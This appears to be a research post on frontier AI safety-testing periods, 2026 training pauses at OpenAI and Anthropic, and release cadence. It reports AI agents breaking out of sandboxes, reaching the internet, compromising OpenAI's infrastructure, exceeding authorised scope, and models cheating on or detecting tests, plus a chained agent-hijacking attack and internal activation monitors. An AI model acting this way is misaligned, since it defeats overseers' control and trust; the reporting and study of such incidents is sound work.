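Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested its safety and reliability as well as its skill at useful work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model refused harmful requests and whether cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, could get around its refusals. Other tests covered whether text from outside sources could hijack the model (prompt injection), how often it made things up, whether it obeyed restrictions, and whether it deceived users. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent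 testing organisation, ran their own evaluations.

Developers can run many of these tests on checkpoints while training continues, which is especially useful for dangerous abilities because an early warning gives them time to prepare. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, on preliminary evidence, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements and planned to move development into isolated environments. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Waiting for that confirmation would have delayed the security work by more than three weeks.

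Tests of safeguards have to come later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. Testing a checkpoint from before that training can't show how well the released model refuses such requests.

Some testing continues after release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer, and later tested the released version by attacking it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found and at first thought were useless to attackers. After further analysis, CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. Testers with only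 a few days might have stopped at the first conclusion.

### How long do outside testers get?

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects statements about testing periods from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen checked only some of it, so the list is less reliable than the documents it quotes. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks. The table's last column converts each period into working days.

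| Model and release | Tester | Access or testing period | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 10 weeks before release, inferred from dates | About 50 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
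| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks before release, 3 of them spent testing | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | At most 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

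Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. Only GPT-4o and GPT-5 had testing periods that long, although METR spent about 15 business days testing GPT-5. METR gave preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release, which would have left OpenAI little time to fix a serious problem.

A shorter period may be enough for a modest update. AEF-1, a 2025 standard, also mentions 20 business days, but specifically for "substantially novel systems". Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so testers could presumably reuse some of their earlier work. But Apollo, which received its first checkpoint on 24 January, 12 days before the launch, decided that it would need new experiments that would take a significant amount of time. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released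 the model without one.

In that case the release date limited the testing. If Anthropic had given UK AISI 20 working days instead of three, and waited for it to finish, Opus 4.6 would have come out about three and a half weeks later. Starting the tests on an earlier checkpoint would have reduced the delay, but the released model might then have differed from the one tested.

The list leaves out the many models with no published testing period, and it doesn't show how long the companies' own staff spend on tests. It also covers different testers and models, so it is weak evidence of a trend. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers have complained of getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

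Testers may not be able to use those days fully, because they often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, pointed out that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". He thought this was why the testing periods were short.

More time wouldn't solve every problem with testing. Chan said models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is testing them. Harder tests are also expensive. One testing company wanted to use unpublished software flaws to measure hacking ability, but a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

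Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a dangerous model could already do harm then. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, months before the public would normally have been able to use the newest of them. Testing during training could lengthen training, but it would leave less testing to do before release.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

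The table lists the main pauses and postponements. Most affected training or internal use, which a company can pause without changing a release date.

| What the company held back | Planned date | What happened | Reason the company gave | What went ahead meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos, general release | Unknown | Held from February to June | Too dangerous for the public | Restricted access to Mythos; other Claude models |
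| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Already running | Paused for two weeks in the summer | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | Work that met the new security rules |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Unknown | On hold until 28 August | Need for more evidence of alignment | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Already running | Paused for 11 days, until 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Tests of the company's defences |
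| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | October | Shelved | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Not known |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | November | January at the earliest | Protection of the model's weights; better alignment | Smaller-scale work; new Fable and Mythos versions |

### Did the summer pause delay Astra?

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Containers are the isolated environments where a model practises programming.

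OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided which pieces of work could resume. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. By 18 August, some Astra training met the new security requirements, but engineers still had to move a significant amount of work to safer environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. In a later post, it said the pause "did not halt all research".

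The pause covered training related to Astra and future versions, so it could have delayed the release on 3 September. But OpenAI had announced no earlier date. A press account on LifeArchitect's page *GPT 6* indicates that reporters couldn't find out when OpenAI planned to release the model, and that OpenAI hadn't decided whether to call it GPT-6. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning would have delayed Astra by two weeks only if nothing else was delaying the release and OpenAI still wanted to do all the training it had planned.

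OpenAI could also have made up the time by training less, since reinforcement learning has no fixed end. A pause can therefore make a model slightly less capable without making it late. Without OpenAI's original schedule and training plan, we can't tell which happened.

The hold on the largest planned run probably had little effect on Astra. OpenAI restarted that work on 28 August, six days before Astra's rollout began. Reflection's main reinforcement learning run for Beam took four weeks, and a larger one would be unlikely to finish in less than a week, so the postponed run was most likely for a later model. Axios reported that Astra itself came from OpenAI's largest training run up to that point, which makes the two runs easy to confuse.

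The release date also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited group of organisations so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Altman had said in August that he didn't want to keep powerful models to "a chosen few", and OpenAI planned wider access within days. The public version still had limits on its most powerful hacking abilities, which allowed OpenAI to release the rest of the model without waiting until it was safe to offer everything.

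### Security work that continues after a pause

Some safeguards introduced after a pause use computing power in every later run. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity for every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, although the amount varies widely.

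If the monitors have to share a fixed number of chips with the model, and training spends nearly all its time waiting for the model's attempts, the run would take about 20 percent longer. That would add five or six days to a four-week run like Beam's. With enough additional chips, the company could keep the original schedule, but those chips would not be available for other work.

Alerts can also stop the work. When the system finds a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This adds little time if serious alerts are rare, but delays from frequent false alarms could add up over a long run.

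### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

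During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, including through previously unknown flaws in open-source software, one of them in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. Testing the defences therefore created new work, just as testing a model can lead to more training.

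The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also links the pause, which it calls the second in three months, to reports that agents collecting data on US government websites had gone beyond their tasks. OpenAI paused important reinforcement learning for two weeks in summer and 11 days in September, or about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. This doesn't mean it lost a third of its research time, because other work continued and the two pauses covered somewhat different training.

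OpenAI announced the end of the pause on 23 October, three weeks after it had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

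In September, Reuters also reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a safety problem stopping a release. OpenAI could still correct the behaviour with more training or reuse the base model, so the work may not be wasted.

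### The models Anthropic held back

Anthropic withheld Mythos, then its most capable model, from general release between February and June 2026. It announced the model in April but considered it too dangerous for the public. An unauthorised group gained access to it on the day of the announcement. The programming blog techtrenches.dev quotes a later post by Amodei saying that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

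The hold is evidence that not every company now releases a model soon after training it. If Mythos was ready for use in February, ordinary customers waited at least four months for it, while the organisations that got access in April waited only about two. Anthropic had other models to sell in the meantime. It released Opus 4.6 in early February, and customers were using Opus 4.7 by May.

Anthropic has also delayed other releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, weren't good enough. Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei gave no dates for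 either delay.

Testing led to another interruption. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that four Anthropic models had reached real computer systems during security evaluations because a partner had mistakenly left internet access on. Anthropic suspended some pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. A company that suspends tests may learn about a new model's abilities later than planned, even if training continues.

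### Anthropic's six-week postponement

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. The company wanted to improve its alignment work and its protection of model weights (the parameters, which a thief could copy). No security incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents such steps as part of a broader argument for slowing AI development without stopping it.

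Amodei said Anthropic would delay the training run by "at least six weeks". A move from November to January could mean a delay of up to 13 weeks, if it ran from the beginning of November to the end of January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic will postpone the run further if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

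The six weeks apply to a model that hadn't started pretraining, so they won't affect customers until much later. Johnson's article opens by describing them as a delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model, which confuses them with a separate decision. Anthropic had paused some releases because of its misuse classifiers.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company is using the delay. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing some outside software with its own and improving the data and training environments it uses for alignment.

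Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. This could delay the next model longer than scheduled, because if those people had been preparing the training run, some of that work might not be ready in January.

### Is six weeks a substantial delay?

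Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead over a competitor three months behind. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so the same delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. These comparisons assume that competitors keep working at the same speed and that Anthropic doesn't make up any of the lost time.

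But Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a footnote in which Amodei says that continuing smaller-scale work will make up for part of the delay, though far from all of it.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After six weeks at that rate, a developer should need about 12 percent less computation to reach the same result. On the same chips, a three-month pretraining run would finish about 11 days sooner, recovering about a quarter of the six weeks.

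Anthropic could recover less than that. Epoch AI's rate applies to the whole field, and Anthropic has moved researchers away from the work that produces better algorithms. It may also use the improvements to train a better model instead of a faster one. On the other hand, some preparation might have run late even without the postponement. Anthropic could then have used the extra time to finish it, and the postponement would have delayed the release by less than six weeks.

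### Was this the delay in Anthropic's S-1?

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October, before selling its shares. In a passage quoted by techtrenches.dev, it told investors that it had recently delayed the start of pretraining for a new base model by "more than a month" to protect its weights from theft.

This is very probably the same delay. Both announcements concern the pretraining of a new frontier model, and both give the security of its weights as a reason. "More than a month" is consistent with at least six weeks. The timing also fits, because Anthropic could already have decided by late October to postpone a run planned for November.

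It isn't certain that the S-1 and the essay describe the same delay. The essay gives better alignment as a second reason, and neither announcement, as reported, names the model. Hindustan Times wrote that Anthropic "paused training", which suggests an earlier interruption that had already ended. But the article then describes a delay to pretraining, and a company can delay a run before it starts. Unless Anthropic discloses a separate earlier postponement, adding the S-1's month to the essay's six weeks would almost certainly count the same delay twice.

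### Can outsiders check the dates?

Techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining, so it could have described an ordinary delay as a safety measure. The blog suggests that safety announcements help the company's image, since they have often come around the time of a product launch or share sale.

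The S-1 is the best answer to part of this objection. A false statement to investors can have legal consequences, so techtrenches.dev accepts that Anthropic did move something. The filing also presented training delays as a risk to revenue and competitive position. Anthropic therefore probably didn't invent the postponement for the November essay. But the filing doesn't establish how long the delay was or rule out that other problems contributed to it.

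The blog's own argument has a similar weakness. It cites Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November as evidence that the products that mattered for sales "arrived on schedule". These releases show that Anthropic kept selling new models, but outsiders haven't seen the product schedule either, so they can't tell whether each one was on time. Amodei also says the company pushed back some launches.

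Delays are easier to check when a company has announced a release date. In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed an open model for more safety tests a week before it was due, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. It had already delayed the model by a month. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had missed its dates, but they had to take its word for the reason.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. Evaluators working inside the companies could do some of the verifying. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". With the original schedule and the computing records, they could confirm when a training run was supposed to start and when it did.

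METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so it was probably there when the company decided on the postponement. But its report was about how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Embedded evaluators could settle the question of dates only if Anthropic let them see the training schedule and publish what they found.

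## If each model takes so long, why do new ones appear so often?

Developers can release new models often partly because they work on several at once and partly because they make several releases from the same base model. For example, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November 2026, three weeks before it disclosed that it had postponed pretraining for its next model. Customers didn't have to wait for the postponed model because others were much further along.

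### How many projects run at once?

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects how often a developer releases models with how long each one takes:

projects under way = releases per month × development latency in months

A developer that releases a model every two months and takes 12 months to build each one has six projects under way at a time (0.5 models per month × 12 months). These figures are all long-run averages, so the projects don't have to be equally long or evenly spaced, but the developer has to start new ones about as often as it finishes old ones. Any projects it later cancels are in addition to these six.

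If every project takes exactly 12 months, the projects under way today are the ones that will be released over the next 12 months. A developer that released six models last year and will release 12 next year therefore has 12 under way now, so counting past releases underestimates the workload of a company that is speeding up.

Rearranging the formula gives the release interval as latency divided by the number of projects. A developer can halve the interval by finishing each project in half the time or by running twice as many projects at once. Outsiders who see only the release dates can't tell which it did.

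Six projects don't need six full sets of chips, because they are at different stages. Little's law also applies to each stage, so if pretraining takes three of the 12 months, an average of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 projects are in pretraining at any time. A developer can stagger its teams so that one pretrains a model while another does post-training and a third runs small experiments. This works less well when a project overruns, because the next one may have to wait for the same chips or specialists.

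### Several releases from one base model

A developer can skip pretraining by doing more post-training on a base model it already has. DeepSeek's R1, Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking and Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think were all made this way.

Developers also release smaller versions of their large models. They can train a small model on the large one's answers, a method called distillation, and reuse much of the data and software. The small model may still need its own pretraining, but on far fewer chips. Arcee trained Trinity Nano for about as long as Trinity Large, with a quarter as many GPUs.

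The next table shows how these routes add up for an invented developer that releases one model a month.

| Kind of release (invented example) | Releases per year | Latency of each | Projects under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| New large base model | 1 | 18 months | 1.5 |
| Smaller version | 3 | 4 months | 1 |
| Further post-training | 8 | 3 months | 2 |
| All releases | 12 | 4.5 months on average | 4.5 |

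The developer's 12 releases take an average of only 4.5 months each, even though the model that most of the others depend on takes 18 months. The developer therefore has four or five projects under way at a time, rather than the 18 it would need if every release took 18 months.

Real companies probably work in a similar way, since Lambert says each does only a few large pretraining runs a year. But it is often unclear which releases came from those runs.

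| Release | New pretraining? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Yes | OpenAI staff described the run |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | No | Made from V3 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking, April 2026 | No | Same base model as the Preview |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Unclear | Used less training computation than GPT-4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Unclear | Came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5 |
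| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Probably | OpenAI's largest training run up to then |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5. That is far too short a time to plan and build a new base model, but Opus 4.6 could have come from one that Anthropic started long before it released Opus 4.5. We also can't tell from a model's name whether its base model is new, since Anthropic sold two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name.

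### How quickly have release intervals shrunk?

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 releases of leading text and reasoning models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI between March 2023 and July 2026. Segreto checked the dates against the developers' announcements and a public timeline, and counted models launched together on the same day as one release.

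| Average days between releases | 2023, from March | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven companies together | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic | Not given | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Google | Not given | Not given | Not given | Longer than in 2025 |

The count omits at least one model. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Axios reported the launch of Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026. Adding it to the 23 models Segreto counted for 2026 would barely change the average for the whole group.

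The eight-day figure depends on how many companies are counted as well as how often each one releases a model. If two companies each release a model every 60 days, on evenly spaced dates, a new model appears every 30 days. If four more companies join them at the same pace, one appears every 10 days, even though no company has become faster. Segreto therefore calls the industry's apparent speed "largely a composition effect", and notes that adding Alibaba, Mistral, Z.ai and MiniMax would shorten the gaps further.

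Counting all seven companies together makes new models seem to appear about four times as often as they do at either of the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, but both have also sped up. Between 2024 and 2026, the average gap between releases shrank by a factor of 3.6 for the seven companies together, 2.9 for OpenAI and 4 for Anthropic. Google, by contrast, slowed down in 2026.

How often new models seem to appear depends at least as much on what counts as a release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists four tiers of Claude: Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. In the ten months from November 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic followed Opus 4.5 with five new versions (4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5), or one every two months. If it updated all four tiers at that rate on different days, a count of every variant would show a release every 15 days on average. A company that expanded from one tier to four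 could therefore seem to release models four times as often, even if it updated each tier no more often than before.

Comparisons over longer periods can also mix different kinds of release. Segreto contrasts recent intervals with the 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that comparison leaves out GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Counting only whole-numbered models in the early years but including versions such as GPT-5.5 later makes the speedup look larger than it was.

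The models from OpenAI's best-documented large training runs came out much further apart than its 35-day average. GPT-4.5 came out about 23 months after GPT-4, and Astra about 18 months after that. OpenAI may have pretrained other large models in between, which would make the true intervals shorter. It hasn't disclosed enough about its releases for us to divide them cleanly into new base models and updates.

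Part of the acceleration since 2024 probably can't be repeated. Segreto argues that companies used to save improvements for one large annual release and then began selling smaller ones as soon as they were ready, a change they can make only once.

Segreto nevertheless extends the trends until they reach daily releases, around 2031 for Anthropic and 2033 for OpenAI, but doubts they will hold. Little's law is another reason to doubt them. With an average latency of 4.5 months, a company that released a model every day would have about 137 projects under way at once. With only ten projects, it would have to finish each one in ten days, which is enough time for only the smallest updates.

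### Why companies rarely wait

A company that saves its updates for a larger release might lose its lead while it waits. Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It found that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks.

At that rate, the lead would change about four times in the seven months between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release. Even the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most outside testing would last more than half as long as a typical leader stays ahead. But some changes in the lead may have been too small for customers to notice, and the leader in general ability may be worse than a rival at the work a particular customer needs.

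These figures support Buck and Anders's argument in *How useful is the information you get* that competition has shortened the time companies keep models internal. Their own evidence is fairly thin, since they give only GPT-4 and o1 as examples of long waits. They point out that ChatGPT's success gave OpenAI a large lead, which has since shrunk considerably. A company that expects a rival to release something similar within weeks has less to gain from holding back a finished model.

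Sales give a developer another reason to hurry. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's report on its S-1, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Azhar (2026) gives the same figure in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* and writes that new models seem to be the key to new growth.

The figure shows how quickly customers move to new models, but not how much money Anthropic would lose by releasing them later. Many of those customers would presumably have kept paying for the previous version if Anthropic hadn't replaced it. A company that updates its main products every two months will also earn most of its money from recent models almost automatically. To measure that loss, we would need to know how many customers would have left for a competitor or used Claude less if the new models had come later.

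Anthropic's quarterly growth is slightly better evidence. Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that growth rose from 48 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 132 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and that the S-1 lists Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, among the reasons. But Anthropic also launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January and was spending more on advertising, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the increase came from the model.

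Growth then fell from 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 percent in the third. Mowshowitz connects this with a period of weaker models from Anthropic. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable users, and claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter anyway. If his main explanation is right, frequent releases didn't protect Anthropic because customers wanted better models and not just newer ones.

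The episode also counts against Segreto's claim that companies lose revenue to competitors within a quarter if they slow their releases. Anthropic's revenue still rose by almost half during this period. Large customers may need time to switch, or may prefer Claude for reasons that a few weak releases don't change.

Competition from cheaper models adds to the pressure. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months. Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 percent in September.

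If a developer has only about four months before customers can get similar performance from an open model, delaying a finished model's release by two months could use up half of its most profitable period. The loss would be smaller if open developers depend on the released model to catch up. Buck and Anders think open developers have probably used a good deal of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and they can't do that without access to the other model.

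### When the best model stays inside

Anthropic held Mythos back for a long time despite competition. The US government has also caused delays by placing export controls on Claude Fable and restricting the public release of GPT-5.6, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*.

Anthropic's lead of several months made it easier to delay Mythos. Buck and Anders suggest that a company with a more secure lead might keep its best model for internal use even without a safety concern, especially if its AI systems speed up its own research.

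In April 2026, the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at customer prices, exceeded its monthly staff costs (excluding share-based pay) for the first time, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Customer prices may overstate both the cost and the benefit of this use to Anthropic. Still, a developer with limited chips has to choose between serving customers and giving its staff more computing power, and the second choice becomes more attractive as the models get better at research.

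In August 2026, Anthropic also published a risk report on "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. The model was slightly more capable than Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic单季收入破百亿，比Mythos 5还强的模型又曝光*, a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Staff used both models heavily for programming, generating data and running agents. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2's abilities than in its assessments of public models.

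The report includes results from CoBench, a test based on 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development. The model gets only the code and documents that existed when each problem arose, and has to find the cause that engineers later identified. Model 2 solved 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff completely would score at least 85 percent.

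The gap between Model 2 and Mythos 5 may be smaller than it appears from those scores. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, more than Mythos 5, so CoBench doesn't rank the models in order of general ability. On Anthropic's internal capability index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic saw clear improvements on many internal tasks, but they were much smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

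Model 2 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was using a secure lead to keep its best work private. The company was struggling against OpenAI that quarter. It may have found Model 2 too expensive to serve, or too similar to Mythos 5 to be worth preparing for release. Its plans could also change. Buck and Anders wrote that Anthropic didn't intend to release Mythos either.

### Is it safer to release later?

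AI Futures Notes argues that delaying public release can make AI more dangerous if the developer keeps using the model internally. The developer's staff might use the model to build a more capable successor. If the first model has harmful goals, or serves a small group of people, it could pass those goals on to the successor. Testing the successor just before its public release might then be too late, because it could hide its goals or influence the decision to release it. Meanwhile, the public would know less about what AI can do and have less time to prepare.

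On this view, a company should delay public release only if it also slows development and internal use. For models that can fully or almost fully automate AI research, AI Futures Notes even suggests that it would be better to release them publicly before staff use them for that research. Giving a model to a few outside organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos, would provide only a small part of the benefit of a public release.

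AI Futures Notes acknowledges several serious objections to releasing models without delay. A public model can help criminals and terrorists, so a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Competitors can use the model in their own research or train on its answers, which could speed up AI development and shrink the leader's advantage. Using a model internally first may also help its developer find out whether it is safe. The argument for prompt release is strongest for future systems that do most of the research themselves. Current models at the level of Mythos pose little risk of a global catastrophe, according to AI Futures Notes.

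Releasing a model doesn't necessarily tell outsiders much about it. Buck and Anders expect companies to sell more finished products, such as coding agents, partly because these have higher profit margins than direct access to a model. Outsiders would then find it harder to work out what the underlying model can do.

Disclosure rules could give the public some information without requiring a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before releasing a frontier model. AI Futures Notes raises the concern that requirements like this could widen the gap by delaying only public use. But SB 53 also covers unreleased models, since developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks of using them internally.

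## Does long development time slow the growth of capabilities?

A model that takes 18 months to build contains some old ideas by the time customers can use it. But the long development time slows the developer's rate of improvement only if the next project has to wait for lessons from the finished model.

### When projects overlap

Suppose that a(t) is the capability of the best model a company could plan at time t, and that the model comes out L years later. Released capability is then

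r(t) = a(t − L)

The best score on the ECI has risen by about 15 points a year recently. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. At this rate, a one-year latency puts a company's releases 15 points behind what it could plan now, but they still improve by 15 points a year.

Their growth differs from 15 points only while the latency is changing:

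growth of r = growth of a × (1 − yearly change in L)

For example, a model released this January might have taken 1 year to build, and one released next January might take 1.1 years. The company would then have planned the second model 0.9 years after the first, so the second benefits from 0.9 years of further progress and gains 13.5 points.

| Latency | Points behind current plans | Yearly growth of released capability |
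|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 year | 15 | 15 points |
| Constant at 1.5 years | 22.5 | 15 points |
| Lengthening by 0.1 year each year, from 1 year | 15, plus 1.5 each year | 13.5 points |
| Shortening from 1 year to 6 months during one year | 15, falling to 7.5 | 22.5 points that year, then 15 |

A company that shortens its latency therefore seems to speed up for a while, even if its researchers are learning no faster than before.

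The 15-point gap is probably an overestimate, because developers change their plans during a project. The K2 Team altered its data mix partway through pretraining, and post-training can use ideas that nobody had when the project began. If half of a model's improvement came from ideas a year old and half from ideas three months old, the average age would be 7.5 months and the gap would be about 9 points.

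### When each model has to teach the next

If a company can't plan a new model until it has learned from the last one, its progress is

growth = gain per generation ÷ cycle time

Cycle time is the time between when a developer can start learning from one model and when it can start learning from the next. A company that gains 15 points per generation and needs a year for each one improves by 15 points a year. If the cycle lengthens to 18 months, growth falls to 10 points a year, unless the longer project also produces a larger gain. A gain of 22.5 points would keep the old pace. Developers often make projects longer to get larger gains, so a longer cycle doesn't necessarily mean slower progress.

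Most companies are probably between these extremes. Suppose a third of a company's progress depends on finished models and the rest continues regardless. If the cycle lengthened from 12 to 18 months and the gain per generation stayed the same, growth would fall from 15 points a year to 13.3.

If a company loses six weeks once, its later models all come out six weeks late, but growth returns to its old rate. If it instead adds six weeks to every one-year cycle, growth falls from 15 points a year to about 13.4 and stays there.

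### Which lessons need a finished model?

Researchers can learn a lot from small experiments while a large model is still training, as long as they have spare chips. The K2 Team used small experiments to choose its batch size. Developers don't have to wait for one generation of models to be finished to learn lessons like these for the next.

Developers can learn other lessons only from a large run, but they don't need to finish the model first. Arcee's engineers found the problem with Trinity Large's experts during the first days of the run, months before the fuller version came out. OpenAI's de-risking runs for GPT-4.5 did depend on a finished model, because the researchers started from GPT-4's configuration, but GPT-4 was already available when they began.

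Developers need a finished model, or at least a good checkpoint, before they can use its answers as training data, use it to score another model's attempts, or give it research work. These uses are the most likely reason developers would have to wait for one generation before building the next. They don't require a public release, so a company can use an unreleased model to build its next one.

Developers learn from public use what customers will pay for and how attackers behave. CAISI, for example, kept studying ChatGPT Agent after its release. These lessons probably matter more for products and safeguards than for benchmark scores, so a late release may do little to slow a developer's progress on the ECI.

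### Growth since 2024

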